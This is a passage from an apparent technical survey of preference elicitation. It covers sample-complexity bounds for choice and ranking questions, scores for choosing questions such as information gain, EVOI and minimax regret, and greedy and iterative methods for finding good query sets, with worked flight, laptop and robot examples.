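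Lee and colleagues were the first to prove a benefit in this setting. Their system chooses a set Sₜ of up to k responses in round t and receives a full ranking. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes faster, the expected shortfall of the responses it finally picks is at most of order

(d/T) √(Σ 1/|Sₜ|), summing over the T rounds

where |Sₜ| is the number of responses shown. If every question shows k responses, this becomes d/√(kT), so the number of rankings needed for a given accuracy falls in proportion to 1/k.

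They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of d/(k√T). This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √k, so the number of rankings needed could still fall as fast as 1/k². The Fisher information suggests that the upper bound is closer to the truth. A ranking has k − 1 stages, and each contributes at most one unit of information, so the total grows no faster than k.

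The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it looks, because the term that shrinks faster starts out very large. In the version of the method that breaks rankings into pairs, this term is d²e^(6B)/T, where B limits the length of the weight vector. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term overtakes it only after about d²k·e^(12B) rankings, which is about 20 million with five features, five responses per question and B = 1. Lee and colleagues' simulations show a benefit within 200 rounds, so this delay probably also reflects the proof technique.

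### When the options differ clearly

Saha and Gopalan's worst case is a large group of options that are almost tied. Larger questions help a great deal at the other extreme, where people make no mistakes and each k-way choice eliminates k − 1 options for good. Finding the best of n options then takes (n − 1)/(k − 1) questions, rounded up. For 100 options, that is 99 pairwise questions, 33 four-way questions or 11 ten-way questions.

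Most real problems lie in between. Suppose 99 of 100 options are tied and the best one has a utility 3 higher, with γ at 1. If the system asks about random pairs, the best option wins 1.9 of every 100 questions, and each of the others wins about 1. If it asks about random sets of ten, the best option wins 6.9 of every 100 and each of the others wins 0.9, so the best option stands out much sooner. But if its advantage is only 0.2, it wins 1.1 of every 100 pairwise questions and 1.2 of every 100 ten-way questions, so the larger sets help much less. In their 2019 paper, Saha and Gopalan therefore say only that learning from winners cannot improve with k "uniformly across all problem instances".

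The system may also observe something besides the winner, such as the full rankings that Lee and colleagues' improvement depends on. *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (Cesa-Bianchi and Papini, 2026) analyses a platform that shows k of n products in each round to maximise their total reward. The rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds, and the user chooses each product with probability proportional to its reward. Regret is how far the platform's total reward falls short of the best fixed set's.

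If the platform sees only which product won and the reward for that product, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the platform may never learn to choose well. This is because two different assignments of rewards can produce identical answers but have different best sets. If the platform sees the winner and the total reward, regret is of order k√(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If it sees only the total, regret is of order k^(3/2)√(nT), so also seeing the winner reduces regret by a factor of √k.

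Showing more products still doesn't reduce the regret per product. Regret here is summed over the k products shown, and dividing it by k gives √(nT) per product, whatever k is. If the platform sees the reward of every product, regret per product is √(nT/k), which falls as k grows. As with choices and rankings, larger sets help when the feedback covers more than the winner.

For some goals, a larger k can make learning harder rather than easier. When the platform wants a high reward from the winner alone, and sees the winner and its reward, Cesa-Bianchi and Papini prove a lower bound of order √((n/2k)ᵏT). With 100 products, ignoring constants, this bound is about six times higher for sets of four than for pairs. The platform has to learn which products work well together, and there are far more combinations of four than of two.

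### Counting effort instead of questions

All of these results are based on the number of questions, but a question with more options takes longer to answer. Suppose people answer a choice question by comparing their current favourite with each new option in turn. A question with k options then takes k − 1 comparisons, and with equal utilities the information per comparison is (1 − 1/k)/(k − 1) = 1/k. That is 0.5 for a pair and 0.25 for a four-way choice. A ranking of four options provides up to about 0.41 units per comparison, since sorting them takes at least 4.67 comparisons on average. By this measure, pairwise questions are the most efficient.

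But besides comparing options, people have to read the prompt or recall what the trip is for, and they do this once per question, however many options it shows. Whether a larger question is worthwhile therefore depends on how long it takes, and the information totals give the break-even times. With options of equal utility, a four-way choice is worthwhile if it takes less than 1.5 times as long as a pairwise question, and a ten-way choice if it takes less than 1.8 times as long. No choice question between such options is worthwhile if it takes twice as long, but a ranking of four can take up to 3.8 times as long. When the options differ so clearly that people make no mistakes, a four-way choice eliminates three options instead of one, so in a search for the best option it can take up to three times as long as a pairwise question.

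## How to score a candidate question

A system that could ask any of thousands of questions needs to score each one so that it can ask the best. Machine learning researchers call this problem active learning. The learner chooses which examples a person should label, usually because labels are expensive, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it is given a fixed set of labelled examples. For a choice question, the set of options S is the example, and the person's answer is a label with k possible values. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) show that, in their model, learning from pairwise questions is the same as training a classifier on pairs of items, where the label is the item the person prefers.

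There are two types of scores for questions. Information-theoretic scores measure how much the system expects to learn, regardless of how it will use the knowledge. Decision-theoretic scores measure how much the answer is expected to improve a particular decision. The system has to compute either type before it receives the answer. Below, P(x | S) is the probability it assigns in advance to the answer x, calculated by averaging P(x | S, w) over its belief about the weights w.

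### Volume removed

A simple rule is to ask the question that should eliminate the most candidate weights. If people make no mistakes, the answer x leaves a share P(x | S) of the belief and removes the rest. The average over the possible answers is

volume removed = Σ P(x | S) [1 − P(x | S)] = 1 − Σ P(x | S)²

On the map of Alice's weights, flight B is best in an area of 11.5 out of 36, flight C in 4.5 and flight D in 20. Asking her to choose among these three flights therefore removes 57 percent of the map on average. The score is highest, at 1 − 1/k, when all k answers are equally likely.

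Robotics researchers have used the same formula with response models that allow mistakes, where it has a serious flaw. It scores a question the same whether the answers are equally likely because the system doesn't know what the person wants or because the person can't tell the options apart. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove that a question showing the same option k times gets the maximum score. People would pick each copy with probability 1/k whatever their preferences, so their answer reveals nothing about what they want.

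Nearly identical options cause the same problem. In an example from that paper, a household robot has to learn how fast the user wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the user's ideal. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because this splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for a maximum is imperfect and tends to stop at a local optimum, which may be a more informative question than the useless one with the highest score.

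### Information gain

Information gain corrects this flaw. It is the measure I(w; Y) from the earlier discussion of mistakes, now used to compare questions:

information gain = H(Y) − average over w of H(Y | w)

The average of H(Y | w) measures the noise in the person's answers, so subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer. If all k options are identical, H(Y) and this average both equal log₂ k, and the score is zero, the lowest possible.

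We can score the robot's question by assuming that the user loses one unit of utility for each metre per second between an option and the ideal speed, and chooses according to the logit model with γ = 1. The table compares the question about 4.9 and 5.1 with one about 2 and 8.

| Speeds shown | Volume removed | H(Y), in bits | Average H(Y given w), in bits | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
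| 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.244 | 0.756 |

Volume removal gives the two questions the same score, although the second provides about a hundred times as much information. Most users have a clear preference between 2 and 8, but the robot can't predict which they will choose. Bıyık and colleagues call such questions easy, and the participants in their user study agreed.

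The same mistake occurs elsewhere in active learning. Houlsby and colleagues discuss a method that maximises H(Y) alone. This is harmless when every example is equally noisy, because the omitted noise term is then constant. In classification the noise varies, so the method can keep selecting the examples whose labels are most random.

Information gain also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about w. Computing it that way would be expensive, since the system would have to update its belief for every possible answer to every candidate question, then measure the entropy of a distribution over many weights. The version above needs only the probabilities of k answers. With M samples w₁, …, w_M from the current belief, the estimate is

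(1/M) Σ Σ P(x | S, wᵢ) log₂ [P(x | S, wᵢ) / P̄(x | S)], summing over the options x and the samples i

where P̄(x | S) is the average of P(x | S, wᵢ) over the samples. The cost is of the same order as for volume removal. A neural network has no explicit belief to sample from, so *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes training several reward models on the same data and using them as the samples. The best question is then one where each model is confident but they disagree with each other.

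*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which is about questioning experts on cause and effect, gives another interpretation of information gain, as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old belief and the new one. Maximising it therefore means asking the question expected to change the belief most, whether or not the change matters for any decision.

### Expected value of information

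The expected value of information, or EVOI, takes the decision into account. Without asking anything, the system would recommend the option with the highest expected utility, EU\*. After the answer x, it would recommend whichever option is best under the new belief. Averaging over answers gives the expected posterior utility, or EPU:

EPU(S) = Σ P(x | S) · max over all options y of E[u(y; w) | x chosen from S]

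EVOI(S) = EPU(S) − EU\*

With the same four equally likely kinds of traveller, the assistant would book flight B before asking anything, for an expected utility of −7.5. If it first asks the traveller to choose between B and D, and she answers without error, there are two possible outcomes. If she picks B, she doesn't mind flying overnight, and B is the best booking, with an expected utility of −6. If she picks D, then D is the best booking, at −8. The average is −7, so the EVOI is 0.5. Since utility is in tens of dollars, the question is worth $5 to her. Asking her to choose from all four flights would reveal which kind of traveller she is and raise the average to −6.5, so that question is worth $10.

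EVOI is in the same units as the value of the decision, so a system can compare it directly with the burden of answering another question. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests using it to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues similarly subtract a penalty from information gain and stop when the best result is negative, but this requires someone to decide how many bits justify a minute of the user's time.

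EVOI is harder to compute than information gain, because each possible answer requires a new search through all the options for the best recommendation. EVOI also requires the designer to know what decision the system will face.

### Worst-case regret

When the system has no probabilities and only a set W of weights that remain possible, it can't calculate any of these averages. Viappiani and Boutilier use regret instead. The regret of a recommendation is how far its utility falls short of the best option's. The system recommends the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and this smallest value is the minimax regret:

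MMR(W) = min over x of max over y and over w in W of [u(y; w) − u(x; w)]

An answer x shrinks W to W(x), the weights under which x is the best option in S. The score of the question assumes that the least helpful answer comes back:

WR(S) = max over x in S of MMR(W(x))

The system asks the question with the lowest WR. In their example, five options have two features each: (0.35, 0.68), (0.9, 0.2), (0, 0.75), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3). The person puts weight w on the first feature and 1 − w on the second, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. The safest recommendation is the fifth option, which isn't the favourite for any w but is never more than 0.5 worse than the favourite. Asking the person to choose between the first and fourth options reduces the minimax regret to at most 0.07, whatever the answer.

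Regret can also be combined with probabilities. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe a rule by Wilde and colleagues for choosing pairs. It looks for two sets of weights, w and w′, that are both plausible but would be costly to confuse. If x is the best option under w and x′ is the best under w′, the rule maximises

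P(w) P(w′) [u(x; w) − u(x′; w) + u(x′; w′) − u(x; w′)]

and asks the person to choose between x and x′. This requires finding the best option for any given weights, which can be difficult when the options are a robot's possible movements.

### Why the best set to recommend is also the best question

An online shop that shows a customer four laptops wants at least one of them to be worth buying, and it also wants to learn from the click. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proved that these aims don't conflict for a single question, although one might expect the most revealing options to be ones that nobody wants.

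The value of a set as a recommendation is its expected utility of selection, or EUS. If people make no mistakes, this is the average utility of their favourite in the set:

EUS(S) = E[max over x in S of u(x; w)]

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate it with Price and Messinger's example of four laptops. Half of the customers are video editors, who care only about processor speed, and the other half are travelling executives, who care only about battery life.

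| Laptop | Battery life (utility to executives) | Processor speed (utility to editors) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest individual expected utilities. But if the shop shows these two, editors take laptop 2 and executives take laptop 3, and each gets a utility of only 0.6. If it shows laptops 1 and 4, each customer finds an ideal machine, and the EUS is 1.0. Listing the k options with the highest individual scores, as many search engines do, can therefore produce a poor set.

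The theorem is that if people answer without error, a set of k options with the highest expected utility of selection (EUS) also has the highest expected value of information (EVOI) of any question of size k. The set's EUS equals its expected posterior utility (EPU). Both results hold for any belief about people's utilities and any form of utility function.

The proof needs two inequalities. The first is that EPU(S) is never below EUS(S). After the person answers, the system could recommend the option she picked, which would give her an expected utility of exactly EUS(S). It recommends something else only if that is better on average.

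The other inequality uses a set T(S), formed by replacing each option in any question S with the best decision the system could make after that answer. For example, an assistant might ask a traveller to choose between flights C and D. As a recommendation, this pair has an EUS of −7.5. If she picks C, she doesn't mind stops, and the best booking is A. If she picks D, she does mind them, and the best booking is B. So T(S) consists of A and B, and the question's EPU is −7.

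If we then show T(S) to the same person, she can take the option that the system would have recommended after her answer to S, or another one she prefers. She does at least as well as she would with that recommendation, so EUS(T(S)) is at least EPU(S). With flights A and B, the four kinds of traveller get −5, −6, −8 and −9, which averages −7, so the two are equal here.

Let S\* be the set with the highest EUS. For any other question S,

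EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S\*) ≤ EPU(S\*)

The middle step holds because no set has a higher EUS than S\*. The chain shows that no question has a higher EPU than S\*, and substituting S\* for S shows that its EUS and EPU are equal. T(S) may contain fewer than k different options if two answers lead to the same decision, but the argument still holds when people make no mistakes, because adding options to reach k can't lower the EUS.

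The best recommendation is always one of the best questions, but a good question can be a poor recommendation. Any two of the four laptops separate editors from executives, so every pair has an EPU of 1.0, including laptops 2 and 3.

The theorem makes the best question easier to find, because computing EUS doesn't require a new search through the catalogue after each possible answer. With n options, this cuts the work of an exhaustive search by a factor of n. EUS also has diminishing returns, which make greedy selection effective. The system never needs to ask about imaginary products to get the most valuable answer, because replacing them with the best real decisions gives a question at least as good.

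The same argument works for worst-case regret. In the five-option example, the first and fourth options are the pair with the lowest worst-case regret as a recommendation. That regret is 0.07, and it is the same when the pair is used as a question.

Researchers in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best design using few evaluations, obtained related results. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proved a version for pairs of options from a continuous space and called the score the "expected utility of the best option". *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to questions with any number of options.

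### What survives when people make mistakes

Under the constant-error model, the theorem holds for sets of at most k options instead of exactly k. The best such set to recommend is also the best such question to ask. A smaller set may be better than a full one because each extra option gives the person another chance to pick something bad by mistake. The replacement argument still works because she is more likely to pick her favourite than any other option, so letting her choose from T(S) is at least as good as before. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, note that the result holds for exactly k options if the system may show the same option more than once.

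Under the logit model, the best recommendation may not be the best question, but the loss is limited. Suppose two options differ in utility by z. A person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(γz)), so the expected loss from mistakes is

z / (1 + exp(γz))

When z is small, mistakes are common but cost little. When z is large, they are costly but rare. The loss is greatest at z ≈ 1.279/γ, where people choose wrongly 22 percent of the time and lose 0.279/γ on average. For k options, the worst case is one good option and k − 1 equally inferior ones, and the maximum loss is

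L((k − 1)/e) / γ

L is the Lambert function, so L(y) is the number that gives y when multiplied by its own exponential. When γ = 1, the bound is 0.279 for two options, 0.463 for three, 0.604 for four and 1.10 for ten.

Viappiani and Boutilier use this bound to repair the proof. Let S be the best question under logit noise. If people made no mistakes, T(S) would be worth at least as much as a recommendation set as S is as a question. Mistakes reduce the value of T(S) by at most the bound, and the best recommendation set under logit noise is at least as good as T(S). The value of that recommendation set as a question is therefore within the bound of the value of S.

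Astudillo and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a system that ignores mistakes when choosing a question, picking the set with the highest error-free EUS even though the answers will follow the logit model. Its EPU is within the same bound of the best EPU possible with error-free answers. This is useful because the error-free score is simpler to calculate and doesn't depend on γ.

The guarantee is stronger when γ is larger. For the four flights, an error-free four-way question is worth $10. With γ at 1, the question is worth $5.76, but the bound guarantees only $3.96 because it allows mistakes to reduce the value by up to $6.04. In three datasets, Viappiani and Boutilier found that mistakes reduced the EUS of a pair by 0.16 to 0.17 on average when γ was 1, compared with a bound of 0.279. When γ was 10, the average loss was below 0.01 and the bound was 0.028.

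If people make many mistakes, the bound can exceed the total possible gain. In the example with five options, if w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and γ is 1, the best pair to recommend is the first and second options, but asking about them has an EVOI of only 0.005. The best question is about the third and fourth options, which differ most, and has an EVOI of 0.020. Asking about the first pair instead loses 0.015, which is well within the bound of 0.279 but is three quarters of the best question's value.

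### When information gain and EVOI disagree

The equivalence applies to EVOI, not to information gain. The two can give different results if we add a third kind of laptop customer, who puts a weight of 0.52 on battery life and 0.48 on speed. This balanced customer's utilities for laptops 1 to 4 are 0.506, 0.548, 0.552 and 0.544. Suppose 30 percent of customers are editors, 40 percent are executives and 30 percent are balanced, and nobody makes mistakes.

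No pair of laptops separates all three kinds. Some pairs separate editors from everyone else, while others separate executives from everyone else.

| Pairs of laptops | Who stands apart | Information gain (bits) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | Editors | 0.881 | 0.285 |
| 2 and 4, 3 and 4 | Executives | 0.971 | 0.274 |

Information gain is higher for the question that separates the executives, because a 40-60 split is closer to even than a 30-70 split. EVOI is higher for the question that separates the editors. After that question, the shop will recommend laptop 4 to both balanced customers and executives, and a balanced customer loses only 0.008 compared with laptop 3. If the shop groups balanced customers with editors instead, it will recommend laptop 1 to both, and a balanced customer loses 0.046. Entropy doesn't measure the size of these losses. Measuring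 information about the customer's favourite laptop rather than her weights wouldn't help either, because each kind of customer has a different favourite.

The difference in EVOI is only 4 percent here, but it can be much larger. Ellis and colleagues point out that many different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so a system that maximises information gain may spend questions on distinctions that change nothing. They also consider robots that learn in one setting and work in another, where some features may matter much less. Their own score asks how similar two plausible reward functions would be after the answer:

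score(S) = average over answers of E[f(w, w′) | answer]

Here w and w′ are two independent draws from the updated belief, and the designer chooses f to measure how closely they agree on what matters, such as the ranking of trajectories in the new setting. Information gain is a special case of this score. In one simulation, a system learned where a robot arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient. It used movements of one make of arm to learn a reward for another. The system learned faster with each of three versions of the new score than with information gain.

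The case for information gain is strongest when nobody knows which decisions will follow. Houlsby and colleagues make this argument, noting that a designer may not know how harmful each error would be or may want a model that serves many purposes. A shop selling one laptop from a known catalogue already knows that the decision is which laptop to recommend. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) adds that some interviews suit neither information gain nor decision-based scoring, because the interviewer has no decision in view and no fixed list of unknowns to resolve.

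### Looking only one question ahead

All of these scores treat the next question as if it were the last. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), which uses both information gain and EVOI, notes that optimising the whole sequence of questions would be ideal. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes this as a sequential decision problem, whose solution would balance the burden of all the questions against how much they improve decisions. That solution is very difficult to compute, so most systems plan only one question ahead.

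This can lead to a poor first question even when people make no mistakes. With the four kinds of traveller, asking about flights B and C has an EVOI of 0.5, the same as asking about B and D. But if the assistant can ask two pairwise questions, it is better to start with B and D. That splits the travellers two and two, so the next question identifies the traveller's kind and the expected utility reaches −6.5. Starting with B and C may leave three kinds, which a second pairwise question can't fully separate, so the expected utility reaches only −6.75. Information gain would have favoured B and D, which gives 1 bit, over B and C, which gives 0.81.

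It is less clear whether maximising information gain at each step comes with a guarantee for the whole sequence. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that there is a guarantee, because questions bring diminishing returns. Ellis and colleagues cite a later paper from the same group for the claim that no guarantee is known. The 2019 argument covers a list of questions fixed in advance. When the system adapts its questions to the answers, an unexpected answer can make the next question more informative than any question was at the start.

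If answers are error-free and some option might suit the person better than the current recommendation, the best question has a positive EVOI. This follows from the theorem, because showing the two options together has a higher EUS than showing the recommendation alone. When people make mistakes, the EVOI can be zero even though several answers together could change the recommendation. Suppose a traveller's favourite is flight A with 90 percent probability and flight B with 10 percent, and that getting her favourite is worth 1 and the other flight 0. She picks the wrong flight 20 percent of the time. If she answers B, the chance that B is her favourite rises only to 31 percent, so the assistant should still book A. No single answer can change the booking, so the EVOI is zero, and an assistant that stops at zero would never ask. But if she answered B twice, with independent errors, the chance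 would rise to 64 percent and the assistant should switch to B. The first question does have a positive information gain, of 0.10 bits.

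## Searching a very large number of candidate questions

The system has to find the question with the highest score, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of options in each question. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 75,287,520 sets of five. With 1,000 options there are about 8.25 trillion sets of five. A computer that scores a million questions per second would need 75 seconds to check every set of five from 100 options and 95 days for 1,000 options. The person is waiting for the next question, so most systems check only a small fraction of the candidates.

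### The cost of checking every set

If the system represents its belief by M sampled weight vectors, computing the expected value of information (EVOI) of one question takes on the order of nkM calculations, because each of the k possible answers requires a new search through all n options. There are on the order of nᵏ sets of k options, so checking them all takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹kM calculations.

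The expected utility of selection (EUS) needs no such search, so computing it takes only about kM calculations per set, or nᵏkM for all sets. When people make no mistakes, the system can maximise EUS instead, by the equivalence theorem, which cuts the work by a factor of n. With 100 options, five per question and 1,000 samples, the number of calculations falls from about 38 trillion to 376 billion.

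The saving is smaller if utility is a weighted sum of features. The expected utility of an option then depends only on the average weights, so the system can average the samples once for each answer and score every option against that average. The extra search therefore matters less, unless the catalogue is large compared with the number of samples.

Even 376 billion calculations are too many to run between two questions. Viappiani and Boutilier cite a proof by Price and Messinger that finding the set with the highest EUS is NP-complete when k can grow, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. They treat k as a small constant, because a screen has room for only a few options, and look for methods in which the number of calculations grows in proportion to n.

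### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds a question one option at a time. It starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds the option that raises the EUS most. Choosing five of 100 options takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 evaluations, and choosing k of n takes at most nk evaluations.

With the four flights and four equally likely kinds of traveller, the assistant starts with flight B, which has an expected utility of −7.5. Adding any of the other three flights raises the EUS to −7. If it adds A, then adding C or D raises the EUS to −6.75, and adding the last flight raises it to −6.5.

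The value of adding D depends on which options are already on the screen. If only B is there, D helps both kinds of traveller who mind flying overnight and raises the average by 0.5. If A is there too, the traveller who minds only overnight flights can take A, which she likes as much as D. Adding D then helps only the traveller who minds both stops and overnight flights, and raises the average by 0.25.

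This pattern of diminishing returns is called submodularity. For any set Q that contains S, and any option x outside Q,

EUS(S ∪ {x}) − EUS(S) ≥ EUS(Q ∪ {x}) − EUS(Q)

It holds whenever people make no mistakes, because a new option helps a person only by the amount it exceeds her favourite so far, and that favourite never gets worse as the set grows.

Submodularity limits how bad the greedy choice can be. Suppose no option has a negative utility, and call the difference between the best possible EUS and the current one the gap. Adding all k options of the best set would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them would close 1/k of it alone, and greedy selection adds that option or a better one. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the EUS is at least

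1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the best possible value. That is 75 percent for pairs, 67 percent for sets of five, and never less than 63 percent. On the four laptops, greedy selection starts with one of the two moderate machines and reaches an EUS of 0.8, while the best pair reaches 1.0.

The guarantee applies to the whole value of the decision, including what the system could have achieved without asking. Starting the same argument after the first option shows that greedy selection obtains at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹ of the best possible EVOI, which is 50 percent for pairs and 59 percent for sets of five. This second bound also holds when utilities are negative.

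These guarantees are weaker when people make mistakes in their answers. Under the constant-error model, EUS is still submodular, but adding an option can lower it. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore use a randomised version of greedy selection, which guarantees at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of the best value, averaged over the algorithm's random choices.

Under the logit model, EUS isn't submodular at all. The system can still run greedy selection on the error-free EUS and ask the resulting question. Its value, as a share of the best possible, is then at least

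1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ − L((k − 1)/e) / (γ EUS\*)

where EUS\* is the best error-free value and L is the Lambert function from the earlier bound on the cost of mistakes. In the example of five options with two features each, the best pair has an error-free EUS of 0.674. The guarantee for pairs is 71 percent when γ is 10 and 34 percent when γ is 1. For sets of four with γ at 1, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

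### Lazy evaluation

Greedy selection can skip most of its evaluations after it picks the first option. The system keeps a list of each option's last calculated gain, largest first. By submodularity, an option's gain cannot have risen since then, so the old figure is an upper limit on the new one.

Suppose the three largest figures on the list are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The system recalculates the gain of the top option and gets 0.35. No other option's gain can exceed 0.30, so the system adds the top option after a single evaluation. If the new figure had been 0.25, the system would have needed to recalculate the next option's gain too. Lazy evaluation builds the same set as ordinary greedy selection, but in the worst case it saves no evaluations. Under the logit model, the old figures are no longer reliable upper limits.

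### Query iteration

Another method of Viappiani and Boutilier, query iteration, improves a whole set at once. It starts with any k options and replaces each one with the option the system would recommend if the person picked it, as in the proof of the equivalence theorem. It repeats this until the EUS stops rising.

In the example with five options, suppose the person's weight w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the system starts with the first and third options, which have an EUS of 0.521. If she picked the first, the system would recommend the second, and if she picked the third, it would recommend the third. The second and third options therefore become the next pair, with an EUS of 0.654. Another round replaces them with the first and fourth, which have an EUS of 0.674. A further round returns the same pair, so the search stops, in this case at the best pair.

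Each round takes about nkM calculations, compared with nk²M for greedy selection. Viappiani and Boutilier did not prove a limit on the number of rounds, but their simulations needed few. A round never lowers the EUS if people make no mistakes or if their mistakes follow the constant-error model. Under the logit model, a round can lower it by at most L((k − 1)/e)/γ.

The search can also stop at a question that reveals nothing. If the system would make the same recommendation whatever the person answered, one round replaces all k options with that recommendation, and further rounds leave them unchanged. Query iteration therefore guarantees only 1/k of the best EUS from an arbitrary start, or half for a pair (again with no negative utilities).

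To avoid the trap, the system can start the set with its current recommendation, draw weights at random from its belief, and add whichever option is best for those weights. If an option already in the set is just as good for those weights, the system draws again. When people make no mistakes, the resulting set has a higher EUS than the recommendation alone, and since no round lowers the EUS, the search can't end with k copies of the recommendation. If nearly everyone has the same favourite, the draws may take a long time, so the system limits the attempts and accepts a smaller set. The search can also start from the greedy set, in which case it never does worse than greedy selection.

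A version of query iteration for worst-case regret starts from a question that takes little computation to find, called the current solution. The system pairs the option with the smallest worst-case regret with the option it could fall furthest short of. In the five-option example, these are the fifth and fourth options, and asking about them reduces the minimax regret to at most 0.10. One round of iteration replaces them with the first and second options, which reduce it to at most 0.07, the lowest limit any pair can achieve.

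### Shrinking the pool

There may be so many options that even one pass through them takes too long. Mindermann and colleagues have Alice choose among reward functions, and their simulations allow for a million possible true ones. They draw 100 at random as a pool and build questions only from those. This loses little, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The system's belief still covers all million, so it can learn that the right reward function is one it never showed. It can also work out in advance how an agent would behave under each of the 100, so it does no planning while Alice waits.

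They also build each question greedily, but they maximize information gain instead of EUS. The first option is chosen at random, because a question with one option has only one possible answer and so reveals nothing. The system then tries each remaining member of the pool as the second option, keeps the one that gives the highest information gain, and adds further options the same way until the question has k. Choosing five options from 100 this way takes about 400 evaluations, compared with 75 million to check every possible question. In their tests, the resulting questions did as well as the best of 10,000 random ones.

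The guarantee for EUS doesn't apply to information gain, because information gain isn't submodular. Adding an option to an empty question provides no information, but adding the same option to a question that already has one can provide 1 bit. Information gain can also fall as the question grows. If two options split people evenly, adding a third that everyone prefers reduces the gain from 1 bit to 0.

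Greedy selection produces questions of every size up to k along the way, so the system can also choose how many options to show. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes dividing each question's expected information by the expected time or effort needed to answer it, and asking the question with the highest ratio. In the earlier flight example with γ at 1, the system would ask the four-way question rather than the best pair if the four-way question takes less than about 1.5 times as long to answer.

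A random pool works badly when few of its options are worth judging, as when a robot moves at random. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) compares two ways to pick 20 of 1,000 trajectories in a simulated tossing task. Uniform sampling produced mostly uninteresting ones, while Poisson disk sampling, which keeps the selected points a minimum distance apart, covered a much wider range of behaviour. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) instead draws reward functions from the current belief and shows the best trajectory for each, so every trajectory shown is one that some plausible person would want.

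Choosing from a fixed set of trajectories is common in robotics. The software library that Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh describe in *APReL* does this, and can also prepare several questions at once so that the person waits less often. Taking the highest-scoring questions would produce near-duplicates, so answering one would make the others redundant. One remedy is to start with a larger group of high-scoring questions and repeatedly drop the lower-scoring of the two most similar ones until the batch is the right size.

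### Questions about policies

A robot's decision is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A robot with four possible actions in each of 20 situations has about a trillion policies. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) show how to find a good k-way question without listing every policy. They assume the robot can ask only one question, its operator answers without error, and her true reward function is one of a finite list of candidates.

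By the same replacement argument as for products, asking about policies loses nothing compared with any other question that has k possible answers.

The search also needs to consider only a small fraction of the policies. A set of k policies divides the candidate reward functions into groups by which policy the operator would pick under each. If a policy isn't optimal for the average reward of its group, the robot can replace it with one that is, without lowering the EUS. Every policy in the best set is therefore optimal for the average reward of some subset of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. With ten candidates there are 1,023 such subsets, however many policies the robot has.

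The number of subsets doubles with each new candidate, so Zhang and colleagues don't list those either. They build the question greedily. If P(r) is the probability of reward function r and V(π, r) is the value of policy π under it, the next policy is the one that maximises

Σ P(r) max(V(π, r) − best value so far under r, 0), summing over the candidates r

They write this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each candidate has a variable that is 1 if the new policy beats the earlier ones under that candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The solver finds the policy and its group of candidates together. Building a question with k policies requires solving k such programs and keeps the 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ guarantee. Solving time grows polynomially with the number of situations and actions but can grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

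People can't easily compare complete policies, so the robot shows short trajectories instead. It looks for the trajectory question whose answer would best predict the operator's answer to the policy question, which means minimising the conditional entropy of the policy answer given the trajectory answer. For each trajectory, the robot picks a reward function from one policy's group and shows part of the best behaviour for it. It doesn't use the greedy policies themselves, because a policy that is best for an average of several rewards may look unlike what anyone wants. The guarantee doesn't cover the switch from policies to trajectories, because there may be no trajectory question that closely resembles the policy question.

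### Planning which rankings to collect

Thekumparampil and colleagues plan a whole series of ranking questions in advance. They look for a design, which gives the share π(S) of the questions that should use each set S. If zᵢⱼ is the difference between the features of options i and j, they choose the design that maximises

log det V, where V = Σ π(S) Σ zᵢⱼzᵢⱼᵀ

The inner sum runs over the pairs in S. The determinant is large when the comparisons cover every direction in feature space, so that no combination of weights remains very uncertain. The design depends only on the features, so the system can compute it before anyone answers.

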